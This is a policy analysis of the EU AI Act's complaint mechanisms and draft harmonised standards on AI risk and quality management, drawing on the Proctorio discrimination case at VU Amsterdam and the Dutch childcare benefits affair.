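Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, took online exams in 2020–21 using Proctorio, an anti-cheating program. Before showing her the questions, Proctorio used an algorithm to check for a face in front of her webcam. She often received the messages "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times had to log in again during an exam. According to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. The university denied discrimination, and in July 2022 she complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

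Ten Klooster explains that the Institute divides the burden of proof in the usual way. In December 2022 the Institute found that Pocornie had substantiated a presumption of algorithmic discrimination, which no one had done before. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's press release.

Pocornie's account established that she had had trouble with the software, and the university agreed that this had happened several times. Her account could not establish that her skin colour was the cause, so the Institute turned to academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. It accepted this general evidence because she had had no effective opportunity to examine the software, and the Court of Justice had allowed general data in similar cases.

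The university now had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. Its evidence so far was weak. The supplier denied any discrimination and cited an external study, but the study was not public and the Institute could not check it. The university had examined its log data but had not adequately compared Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* reports that the university had not provided the other students' average login times.

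In October 2023, the Institute rejected Pocornie's claim about the software. The university's new analysis, based on better log data, had persuaded it that she had not had more problems than other students. The Institute attributed a slow login and a restart to causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Bits of Freedom was sceptical of the statistics in its *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023). One of the university's professors had written the analysis, and analysts disputed it at the request of Pocornie's supporters.

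The logs were better evidence than Pocornie's own account of whether she had lost more time than her classmates, because she could not watch them log in, but they were worse evidence of what she had to do to be recognised. After the ruling, she said that she had had to take her exams with a light in her face while her white fellow students had not. If a student adjusts a lamp until the software finds her face, the log may show a fairly ordinary login, so comparing login times does not show whether students differed in this way.

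Comparing one student with her classmates also reveals little about how well the software detects dark-skinned students in general. Measuring that would take a test with many faces under different lighting. Annex III covers AI that monitors students for cheating, so in a future case an equality body could request such a test under Article 77(3).

The blog post *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* accuses the Institute of believing technology companies over Black women in its ruling. This is a little unfair, since the Institute refused to rely on the supplier's unpublished study and decided the case on the university's data. But the university held those data, one of its professors analysed them, and it got a second chance after its first analysis proved inadequate. Complainants will often be in the same position when the deployer has good records.

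Pocornie succeeded on a point that needed no login data, the university's handling of her complaint. Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, reports in *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* that the university took seven months to start dealing with the complaint and that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The Institute did not fault the university for failing to check the software for bias before using it, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. The ruling was not binding, but VU Amsterdam apologised in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) and promised to review its complaint procedures and reconsider remote exams. Article 85 would not have guaranteed Pocornie the reasoned answer she received after fifteen months.

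### Complaints before the childcare benefits affair

Complaints can also accumulate for years before an authority measures anything. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims, and demanded repayments that many could not afford. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

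Parents objected to these decisions long before the model became a public issue. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who had received complaints, criticised the administration's treatment of about 230 families whose benefits it had stopped in 2014. Three years later, in July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration had processed data on nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that December, and the government resigned a month later. *Mensenrechten in Nederland* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), a government letter to parliament, identifies the affair as the direct reason for Amnesty International's 2021 study of algorithms used by public authorities.

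The parents were right about the harm, but they could not have identified the model as a possible cause because they did not know how the administration selected applications. Officials and strict repayment rules also caused much of the harm, and a perfectly fair model would not have prevented that part. An official who read each complaint as a dispute over missing receipts would have missed both the model's role and the wider pattern.

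Article 85 would not fix this by itself. A parent who does not know that a model selected her would complain to the benefits office, not to an AI authority. The office would then have to recognise that the complaint might concern the model and pass it on.

### Who complains and who does not

Pocornie had an unusual advantage because the software displayed an error message each time it failed to find her face. A rejected job applicant gets no such signal, and even if the council has told her that it uses the program, she has no particular reason to suspect it. Complaints will therefore mostly reveal failures that people can see, which rarely include discrimination in ranking.

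People who notice a problem also differ in their ability to pursue it. Pocornie understood the technology and had the support of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group. Many people have neither advantage, or depend on the organisation they would have to accuse. In FRA's survey of people of African descent in 13 member states, published in 2023, only 9% of those who had experienced racial discrimination had reported it. The survey was not about AI, and people may report even less often when they cannot identify who or what treated them badly.

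It is risky to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a system works. VU Amsterdam argued that no other students had made similar complaints about skin colour, Erasmus Magazine reports. According to NL Times' *Webcam exam software “discriminatory,” doesn’t recognize darker skin tones, says student*, the Racism and Technology Center feared that thousands of dark-skinned students might have had trouble. The number of complaints could not support either position, because nobody knew how many students had struggled without complaining.

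A rise in complaints is also ambiguous. After its interim ruling, the Institute invited anyone who had received a strange or unexplained decision to ask the organisation whether it had used an algorithm, and to contact the Institute if the answers were unsatisfactory. More complaints after that could mean more discrimination, or that more people had heard of the Institute.

Complaint totals from 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to how many people AI systems harm. Nobody could complain under Article 85 until August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council cite delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Before then, people had to complain to bodies with other tasks, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Those bodies may record a complaint about a hiring tool as an employment dispute unless they ask whether an AI system was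 involved, and even if they asked, the complainant often could not say.

The authorities therefore need ways to find problems that nobody reports. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens considers expert supervision of government AI systems necessary alongside the individual right to complain. The Dutch parliament's *Gelijk recht doen* (2022), an inquiry into how legislators can combat discrimination, has a section headed "complaint procedures do not solve everything". An authority that receives a credible complaint about one hiring tool could, for example, check similar tools that no applicant has complained about.

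## What the harmonised standards accept as evidence

When an applicant writes to the company that built the hiring tool to complain of unfair treatment over sick leave, the company has to decide what the letter proves. The letter is clearly relevant to Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But Article 9(8) requires the company to test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined in advance, and the letter contains neither.

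The two provisions conflict less than they seem to, because Article 9(8) applies only to testing. The company must also identify risks, estimate how probable and serious they are, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for those steps. The company can also design a test in response to the letter. For example, it might measure what share of well-qualified applicants with long sick leave reach the top fifty, and decide beforehand how far that share may fall below the share for other applicants.

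Even if the program passes its tests, interviews may reveal a risk that the tests didn't measure. Applicants in a trial might explain that they felt they had to disclose an illness to account for a gap in their CVs. The company would still have to judge whether that risk to their privacy is acceptable. It has no metric for the risk and may never find a good one, so interviews are probably the best evidence it will get.

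The "other interested parties" with whom providers must communicate under Article 17(1)(j) presumably include affected people, but this requirement is easy to meet, since publishing an email address and answering letters counts as communication.

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. The most relevant to qualitative evidence are EN 18286, which covers quality management, and prEN 18228, which covers risk management and is still a draft (hence "pr"). In European standards, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation, while "may" and "can" leave the provider free to choose. A standard that only recommends or permits interviews therefore does not oblige providers to hold them.

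### The risk management draft and its timetable

Providers can rely on prEN 18228 for a presumption of conformity with Article 9 only once the Commission has cited it, which is still some way off. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment.

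National standards bodies have had the draft since 7 May 2026. ISS (2026), the Serbian body, records a 12-week ballot. ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a Greek comment deadline of 30 June, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November. The planned publication date is 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a standards shop's page. That would leave eight months before the high-risk rules apply to the hiring tool, and the Commission would also have to cite the standard in that time.

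ETUC described an earlier version of the scope that explicitly addressed the needs of vulnerable people. The scope of the May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), no longer mentions them, but the definitions do. Under these, people are vulnerable if their circumstances or protected characteristics expose them to more risk, even temporarily, for example after a change in health or the loss of a job. An applicant returning to work after cancer treatment would qualify on both grounds.

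### Observation as objective evidence

The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", and a note adds that it can be obtained through observation, measurement, test or other means. The definition comes from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. The draft omits a second ISO 9000 note, under which audit evidence generally consists of records, statements of fact or other verifiable information. That note was probably left out because it concerns audits, and "other means" is broad enough to cover a statement of fact anyway.

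The definition excludes less than the word "objective" might suggest. If the clerk writes that on 3 March the program ranked an applicant with ten years' experience 180th, she has recorded an event that the company can check against the logs. If she adds that the program is unfair, she has given an opinion, which supports little by itself. Both sentences may be in the same note, and a company that throws the note away because it contains an opinion also loses the record of the ranking.

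The draft defines verification as using objective evidence to confirm that a system fulfils specified requirements. The evidence may come from an inspection, a test or a review of documents. If the company has specified that clerks must be able to tell when a low rank results from missing information, it could verify this by watching several clerks work through applications and noting where they go wrong.

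iTeh Standards reproduces a note under which a system's performance "can relate either to quantitative or qualitative findings". This supports treating a clerk's observation as performance data for post-market monitoring, although a note in a standard cannot determine what "performance" means in the Act. The draft also defines testing broadly, as activities that help people discover and evaluate the properties of an item, and the item can be a user guide as well as software.

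Testing in real-world conditions can also cover non-technical aspects, for example through a usability study. The company could run its program in a council's personnel office for a month, observe the clerks and ask why they followed or overruled particular rankings. It might discover that they stop opening applications below rank fifty, which no test of the model alone would reveal. For the study to count as testing under Article 9(8), the company would also need a threshold. It could plant some obviously wrong rankings and require the clerks to catch nine out of ten. It could then use the catch rate to judge whether oversight works well enough, and the interviews to help explain why the clerks missed some mistakes.

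All of this is permission, because definitions impose no duties by themselves. A provider that ran only automated tests would also have objective evidence.

An earlier version of the draft was more explicit about consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, credits its definition of verification to the risk management draft as it then stood. A note to that definition names four activities that can verify how a provider handles risks to fundamental rights:

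- consultation with people the system may affect, or with their representatives
- testing in real-world conditions
- review by independent experts
- consultation with bodies that enforce fundamental rights

The definition in the May 2026 draft follows ISO 9000 and lacks this note. The drafters may have moved the list to another part of the standard, but if they dropped it, a provider will have to argue from the general definition that consultation can be used for verification.

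### What people perceive and what happened to them

The draft counts any interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even if the person suffers no detriment. One of its examples is reading a person's private information without her consent, which interferes with her privacy even though she may never find out.

Accordingly, under a note to the definition of interference, providers can take into account how individuals and groups perceive the effect on their rights, but these perceptions "are not considered determinative". The example is covert surveillance, which can interfere with privacy even if the person is unaware of it. This limit on perceptions affects how providers will use interviews.

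The note is right about the law. A court decides whether the ranking program has interfered with an applicant's right to non-discrimination, and her feeling that she was treated unfairly does not settle the question. The note also gives companies another reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that their systems respect people's rights.

Providers could easily apply the note too broadly by dismissing everything an applicant says as perception. If she reports that the program recorded her two years of cancer treatment as inactivity, the provider can check this. It needs to separate what she says happened from what she thinks it means legally. It can verify the first itself and ask a lawyer about the second.

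### Deciding which risks are acceptable

Every system leaves some risk, so the provider needs risk acceptability criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The May draft requires providers to set "objective criteria" for this but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO's risk management standard *Medical devices* (2019) contains almost the same sentence.

The approach suits many medical devices better than the hiring tool. A manufacturer can often compare the rate of infections from its device with the rate for existing treatments and with the benefit to patients. The hiring company cannot make such a comparison for an applicant who loses an interview because she was ill. The council gets most of the benefit, in saved time, while the applicant bears the harm.

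The draft defines acceptable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The company could look for evidence of those values in equality law, court judgments or opinion surveys, or it could ask the people who will bear the risk. Testing the program cannot reveal those values, and a meeting of the company's own engineers would be poor evidence of them.

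Consultation is defined as the "process of seeking views before making a decision". Under this definition, a company that presents a threshold it has already fixed is informing applicants rather than consulting them. A note describes consultation as useful for ensuring that providers consider different views when they define acceptability criteria and evaluate risks. This is a recommendation at most. A definition cannot create a duty to consult, which would require a "shall" in the clause on establishing the criteria.

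The draft also has a one-page Annex D, "Objective evidence in relation to the establishment of risk acceptability criteria". The title links evidence to setting the criteria, which comes before showing that a system meets them. Interviews could be valuable when setting the criteria. For example, if applicants explain that a council offers a certain apprenticeship only once a year, the company learns that a wrongly rejected applicant must wait a year to reapply, and it can set a stricter error limit for that kind of recruitment. The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance, so a provider could follow the standard without using it.

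An objective criterion can be stated in words. "No council rejects an applicant with a gap of more than six months until a person has read her application" is a rule an inspector could check. "The program treats applicants with dignity" is a worthy aim, but two inspectors might disagree about whether the program achieves it, and the company could always claim that it does.

The greater weakness is that the provider both writes the criteria and applies them. Two providers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions about the same risk, and each could meet its own criteria. An authority reviewing the file later should therefore ask why the provider chose its criteria and whose views it heard. If the provider cites only what competitors do, that is an important finding about the assessment, even if the system passed every test.

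### Where probability and severity mislead

The draft defines risk as the Act does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main challenges in regulating AI by risk come from the type of risk involved, above all risks to fundamental rights.

Companies often grade a risk's probability and severity from one to five and multiply the two grades. Suppose police use face recognition on a million people a year. The system wrongly delays one person in a hundred for two minutes, and it leads officers to hold five innocent people overnight.

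| Interference | Probability grade | Severity grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute delay for 10,000 people | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Night in a cell for 5 people | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Hardly anyone would think these problems deserve equal attention. The grades don't show how much worse a night in a cell is than a short wait, and multiplying them lets a low likelihood offset a high severity.

Neither the Act nor the draft requires this calculation. A "combination" of probability and severity need not be their product, and a note in the draft says that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. The provider may describe severity in words and decide that any wrongful detention requires further measures, however rare it is. To describe severity well, the provider would need to know what happened to the five people. One may have lost her job after missing a shift, or stopped going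 to the part of town where officers arrested her, and the system's logs would not include either fact.

A better scale would still leave a problem, because rights belong to individuals. A court hearing one of the five cases would ask whether the police had lawful grounds to hold that person, and the 999,995 people they did not hold would be irrelevant.

The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. The prohibition of torture is absolute, so a provider cannot call even a small amount of torture acceptable, even though it may be unable to eliminate the risk of contributing to it. Privacy is a qualified right, so the provider needs to know who will use the system and why, because a police force may have legal grounds for an identity check that a supermarket lacks.

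The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 also cites the risk management draft for its definition of severity, and a note to that definition gave more help with such cases. For risks to fundamental rights, providers were to consider the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people at risk, whether anyone could remedy the harm, and whether it threatened children or others at disproportionate risk. Interviews are a natural source of evidence on several of these points. The May 2026 definition also lacks this list.

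Some of it may remain in Annex C of the May draft, which has five pages on fundamental rights. The annex covers how protection varies between rights and how to establish acceptability criteria for interferences, and it refers to other sources of law. Like Annex D, though, it is informative, so a provider that multiplied two grades without consulting it could still claim to have followed the standard.

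### Consultation in the quality management standard

EN 18286 is further along. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), voting on the final text closed on 11 June 2026, and publication was due on 4 August. The October 2025 draft went out for public comment, and the drafters could change its wording before the vote, so providers should check its clause numbers and verbs against the final text.

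Annex A of the draft describes how a provider should consult people about fundamental rights. The provider should set aside staff and money, identify the groups that the system could harm, and concentrate on those who are disadvantaged or under-represented. It should decide the purpose of the consultation, such as finding risks, setting acceptability criteria or investigating a serious incident. It should then give participants enough information to understand the system, adapt the method to their age and accessibility needs, document the findings and tell participants what resulted from them.

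This is much more useful than the brief suggestion in recital 96, and the timing is better. The provider should start before design begins, when applicants could still persuade it to change the program's intended purpose. By the time the council prepares its FRIA, the provider has already built and sold the program.

Under Annex A, the provider should consult affected people directly and turn to alternatives, such as human rights organisations, only if it cannot. The May draft on risk management calls such organisations, independent experts and ombudspersons "proxies". Proxies are easier to find and often know the law, but a provider that speaks only to them may miss what a first-time applicant would notice. Annex A's order of preference is sensible, since the provider can always ask an expert to interpret what applicants have said.

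Annex A also covers studies that observe how strongly a system affects people. Providers should not begin one until participants know of any material risks and have expressly consented. For example, a company would need applicants' consent before observing how they react to their rankings.

The annex is informative, however, and all its advice uses "should" or "can". In June 2026, CEN still listed stakeholder consultation among the standard's key topics. This suggests that the topic stayed in the standard after the vote, but gives no reason to think that the drafters made consultation compulsory.

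### Which clauses carry the presumption

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has an Annex ZA, which maps the standard's clauses to the law and limits the presumption of conformity to the normative (binding) clauses listed in its table. Not every harmonised standard has this annex.

The limit exists because a provider can comply with a clause only if the clause requires something. If an annex merely recommends consultation, a provider that consults nobody still follows the standard, so compliance with the standard cannot support a presumption that it has consulted. A provider that consults carefully gains no additional presumption, although it will have much better documentation to show an inspector.

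The table below sets out the clauses of the October 2025 draft that concern evidence from deployers and affected people.

| Clause | Subject | Verb | In the Annex ZA table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2.3 | The need to involve deployers and affected people during the system's life | "Shall consider", if applicable | No |
| 8.3.1.2 and 8.4.2.2 | Consultation on fundamental rights at the start and during validation | "Should consider" | Yes, for Article 17(1)(b), (c) and (d) |
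| Annex A | How to consult | "Should" | No |
| 7.3 | Communication with interested parties | "Shall" | Yes, for Article 17(1)(j) |
| 8.7 | Instructions for use, including ways for affected people to contribute to monitoring | "Shall", where applicable | Yes, for Article 17(1)(k) |
| 9.4.3 | Feedback, including from affected people, on whether risk measures work | "Shall" | Yes, for Articles 17(1)(h) and 72 |
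| 9.4.4 | Information from deployers, other interested parties and complaint mechanisms | "Shall", as applicable | Yes, for Articles 17(1)(h) and 72 |

No binding clause in the draft requires a provider to consult anyone before it sells a system. Clause 8.2.3 comes closest, but the provider can consider whether it needs to involve applicants and decide that it does not. The clause is also missing from the Annex ZA table.

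Clause 8.4.2.2 includes an example about AI used in recruitment or staff management, which fits the hiring tool exactly. It describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for providers to learn which effects to investigate. The company can ignore this example, because examples are not binding and this one only illustrates a recommendation. Even a company that followed it might consult only a trade union representing people who already have jobs, and miss rejected applicants.

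Clause 7.3 adds little to Article 17(1)(j). The provider must handle communication with interested parties, including those it identifies through risk management, but it must define procedures only for communicating with authorities. If it discovers that its system breaches the rules, it must inform the parties listed in the draft, which include deployers and market surveillance authorities but not affected people.

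The draft's requirements are much stronger for the period after sale. Under clause 9.4.3, the provider must track whether its risk measures work, using "qualitative or quantitative indicators" and drawing on feedback from internal and external sources, including affected people. The provider could choose purely numerical indicators, but it could not ignore the feedback. This goes further than Article 72(2) of the Act, which lets providers collect data from deployers or other sources but does not mention affected people. Clause 9.4.5 requires procedures for acting on newly discovered risks, such as those revealed by complaints.

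The hiring company has no contact with applicants, so it would have to reach them through the councils. The clause on instructions for use requires the instructions, where applicable, to prescribe measures that give affected people a chance to contribute to monitoring. The company might tell each council to add two questions to its rejection letters and forward the replies every quarter. "Where applicable" leaves some room to avoid this requirement, but a company that sells a program for ranking people would struggle to explain why it does not apply.

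The draft also allows non-numerical criteria in testing. Under clause 8.4, test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. A provider could therefore accept the results of a usability study under a written rule, such as one requiring that no clerk misunderstand what a low rank means. But a standard cannot relax the Act, so the tests that Article 9(8) requires would still need metrics and thresholds.

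The doubt over whether Article 40(1) allows a presumption of conformity for Article 17 is even stronger for Article 72, which is in a different chapter. The only Section 2 provision in the table is the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation and keeping it up to date. A provider might do everything in clause 9.4 and still have an authority dispute whether it has any presumption on monitoring.

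The Commission can also attach restrictions when it cites a standard, so a provider should read the citation together with the Annex ZA table before relying on either. In June 2026 CEN still marked EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized", meaning the Commission had not yet cited it.

An authority whose interviews raise concerns could still challenge a provider that follows EN 18286. The table's entry on risk management applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, and the standard does not establish that compliance. Until the Commission cites a standard on risk management, the authority can argue directly from Article 9 that the provider should have foreseen the effect on people with long sick leave.

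### Drafts on oversight, data and bias

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and entered its public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is the only normative reference in prEN 18228, the May draft on risk management, so some or all of its content also counts as requirements of that standard. If the final version of prEN 18229-1 requires providers to observe people supervising a system under realistic conditions, following prEN 18228 could require that too. Such a requirement would do more to promote observation than all the notes on objective evidence.

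Data quality and bias have separate draft standards, prEN 18284 and prEN 18283. CEN-CENELEC explain in the October 2025 draft that the data standard makes normative references to the bias standard so that providers can meet Article 10(2)(f) and (g) of the Act. Those provisions require providers to examine their data for possible bias and take measures against it.

Measuring bias is mostly statistical work, but someone must first choose which groups to compare. Amsterdam's analysts corrected Smart Check for nationality but did not check whether the model treated parents worse. The hiring company would have no reason to compare people with and without long sick leave unless someone had raised the problem. A bias standard could require providers to record how they chose their groups and whom they asked. If the standard requires only a list of groups, a company can copy the characteristics in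 Article 21 of the EU Charter, which include disability but not a gap in a CV.

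## Whether standards bodies can settle fundamental rights questions

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 only recommends that providers consider consulting affected people before selling a system. Members of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards, decide whether a provision is a recommendation ("should") or a requirement ("shall"). These members are unelected, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish who they work for.

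### How JTC 21 writes a standard

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Most experts join JTC 21 through these bodies. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, explain that anyone can apply to join a national body, for a fee paid by the expert's institution. Experts may come from companies, research institutes or public institutions, or work on their own behalf.

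Separate working groups draft the standards on risk and quality management, data and bias, and human oversight. An editor proposes an answer to each comment on a draft, and an expert who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider. The Commission then reads the draft before the national bodies open it to public enquiry. During the enquiry, anyone can comment through their national body, and the national bodies vote on the draft. Normally, the drafters then revise it in light of the comments, and the national bodies vote again in a "Formal Vote".

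These votes can stop a draft. ETUC reports that in the enquiry on EN 18286, which closed in January 2026, too few national bodies voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The editor proposed answers, and the working group set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June.

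### Votes and resources

| Participant | How it takes part | Vote on the standard | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts and collect comments in their country | Yes | Membership fees and sales of standards |
| Companies | Send experts through a national body | None of their own, but they can help decide their national body's position | The company |
| ANEC (consumers), ETUC (workers), SBS (small businesses) and ECOS (the environment) | Send representatives to JTC 21 | None | Mostly the EU, through grants |
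| Rights organisations, such as Equinet (equality bodies) and 5Rights (children) | Send experts to JTC 21 | None of their own | The organisation, sometimes with help from an EU project grant |
| The Commission | Seven officials observe and advise | None, but it decides whether to cite the standard | The EU |

Unions, consumer groups and small-business groups have more influence over drafting than their voting rights suggest. In its February 2026 reply to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, and ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads a task group on inclusiveness.

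Their budgets are small, however. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS receives €1.65 million for specific projects. These sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and see patchy participation at national level as a limit on their influence. The national bodies hold the votes, so a union that persuades its colleagues in a working group can still lose if no union sits on the national committees.

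Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission replies that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts in a spring 2025 survey.

That survey is inconclusive. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered, and warns that they may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 belonged to the Commission's four groups, and none of the 49 non-respondents did, their share of all 195 would be 38%. "Independent" experts may also include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. And a head count does not show how much time people can spend on drafting. A company can pay an employee to attend every meeting, while an academic may have to fit meetings around teaching.

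### A standard on process

The best argument for letting standards bodies deal with fundamental rights is that they can prescribe how a company gathers and weighs evidence without deciding what a right means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which sets out what CEN and CENELEC must write, leaves room for this by allowing specifications based on processes or methods as well as on technology. It also requires the two bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and to report on how they have enabled societal groups to participate.

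The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, takes a similar approach. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* advises that standards need not prescribe how to treat each risk in every system, but should set clear requirements for the process and its outcomes. A standard could, for example, require the hiring company to identify the groups its program may harm, interview people from each group, record every risk they mention and explain what it did about each one. An inspector could check these steps without being an expert on indirect discrimination, and a court could still rule that the program discriminates.

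The JRC's mention of outcomes matters because a company could follow the process and leave applicants no better off. For example, it could interview three applicants, write down their worries and accept every risk they raised. The JRC therefore wants risk management standards to require strong, documented evidence that the provider has dealt with all the relevant foreseeable risks.

A European standard also has an advantage over an international one, the likely alternative. The JRC notes that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. The Commission rejected the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Under such a standard, a company might treat an unfairly rejected applicant mainly as a threat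 to its reputation.

ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped write EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This suggests that ANEC considered the work worthwhile. The announcement is weaker evidence that ANEC was satisfied with the result, because it comes from the bodies that published the standard.

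### Choices that look technical

Gornet and Maxwell argue that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must determine them. In their view, even a formula for fairness can contain a hidden decision about rights. Their example is face recognition, where an engineer can summarise error rates across groups in several ways. Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served one gives a result that small changes in the test can overturn. An average over all groups is more stable, but it can hide poor performance for one group.

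Suppose a system makes errors for 1% of people in each of nine groups and 11% in a tenth. Its average error rate across the groups is 2%, the same as if it made errors for 2% of people in every group. An engineer might choose the average because it is stable, but would also be deciding that the score need not show the tenth group's higher error rate.

Thresholds raise a similar difficulty. A standard can sensibly specify how long a door must resist fire, but setting a maximum level of unfairness would mean specifying how much discrimination is acceptable. Companies could then describe their systems as "fair enough" and stop improving them. Gornet and Maxwell also worry about the CE marking, which people often mistake for proof of quality. A council buying the hiring tool might take the mark to mean that the tool respects applicants' rights, when it means only that the company has declared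 the tool compliant with the Act.

*The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU’s Artificial Intelligence*, a paper written by the digital rights network EDRi, ANEC and the European Disability Forum while the Act was still a draft, calls fundamental rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of standards bodies. It describes these bodies as dominated by industry and inaccessible to people who cannot afford to take part. The three organisations wanted legislators to write the requirements in enough detail to leave no political or legal ambiguity. They feared in particular that the provision on examining data for bias would leave the interpretation of rights to standards bodies. The final Act kept that provision in general terms, and JTC 21 is now writing a standard on bias.

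ANEC therefore appears on both sides, but its positions are compatible. In their joint paper, ANEC and EDRi accept standards on documentation and processes. Gornet and Maxwell accept standards on how to manage risks or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, as long as these do not set thresholds or decide trade-offs. All of them could accept a standard on how providers should consult people.

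However, rules on process can also involve value judgements. Requiring a company to keep its interview notes settles very little about anyone's rights, but allowing it to consult a trade union instead of rejected applicants affects whose account of the harm it will hear. The make-up of JTC 21 matters almost as much for rules of the second kind as it would for a threshold.

If a standard leaves out thresholds, the company providing the hiring tool decides first what level of unfairness is tolerable, because the draft on risk management leaves acceptable levels to the provider and the tool goes through internal control. Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and courts to decide this, but a court will consider the question only if someone brings a case. They also question whether a provider can legitimately assess its own risks to fundamental rights without outside oversight, which is at least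 as much an objection to internal control as to standards.

They endorse a promising compromise that the legal scholar Johann Laux and two colleagues call "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would require companies to disclose certain information but not set a pass mark. The hiring company might have to report its shortlisting rates under several measures of fairness, along with the problems applicants described. Regulators and judges could then use this evidence to make their decisions.

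### Requirements that two assessors can check

Engineers worry instead that a requirement is useless if two competent people cannot agree on whether a company has met it. The Commission will review the AI standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The JRC adds that too many abstract or open requirements would be highly counterproductive.

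A clause telling companies to "consult affected people appropriately" is too vague for assessors to check consistently. A more specific clause could require a company to interview someone from each group it has identified and to respond to each risk they raise. Two interviewers will rarely hear exactly the same things from applicants, so the findings would not be reproducible in the way a pressure test is, but a second assessor could still check whether the company had met both requirements.

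Another item on the checklist is harder to satisfy. Under it, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or "its competence or resources". Annex A of the October draft recommends setting aside staff and money for consultation. Taken literally, the item would keep a duty to provide these resources out of the binding clauses. But it would also rule out much of any quality management standard, and the Commission's request allows requirements based on processes, so the Commission can hardly apply the item literally to EN 18286.

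Drafters who want a binding consultation clause would still be wise to tie it to the product, for instance by requiring the provider to test its system for the problems that affected people have described.

### What the Commission can do about a weak standard

The Commission's main power is to refuse to cite a standard. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together, which gave the drafters time to respond. However, the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the correct procedure and matches the law. For the final review, it describes in-house expertise in AI and standardisation but does not mention fundamental rights. Reviewers with that background would notice an ambiguous test more readily than a standard's failure to consider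 a group of people.

After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Gornet and Maxwell point out that neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. Under the 2024 wording, it may do so if the standards are late or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", among other grounds. This power applies only if the Commission has not cited a standard covering the requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The Commission would therefore find it much easier to use Article 41 before citing a weak risk management standard than afterwards.

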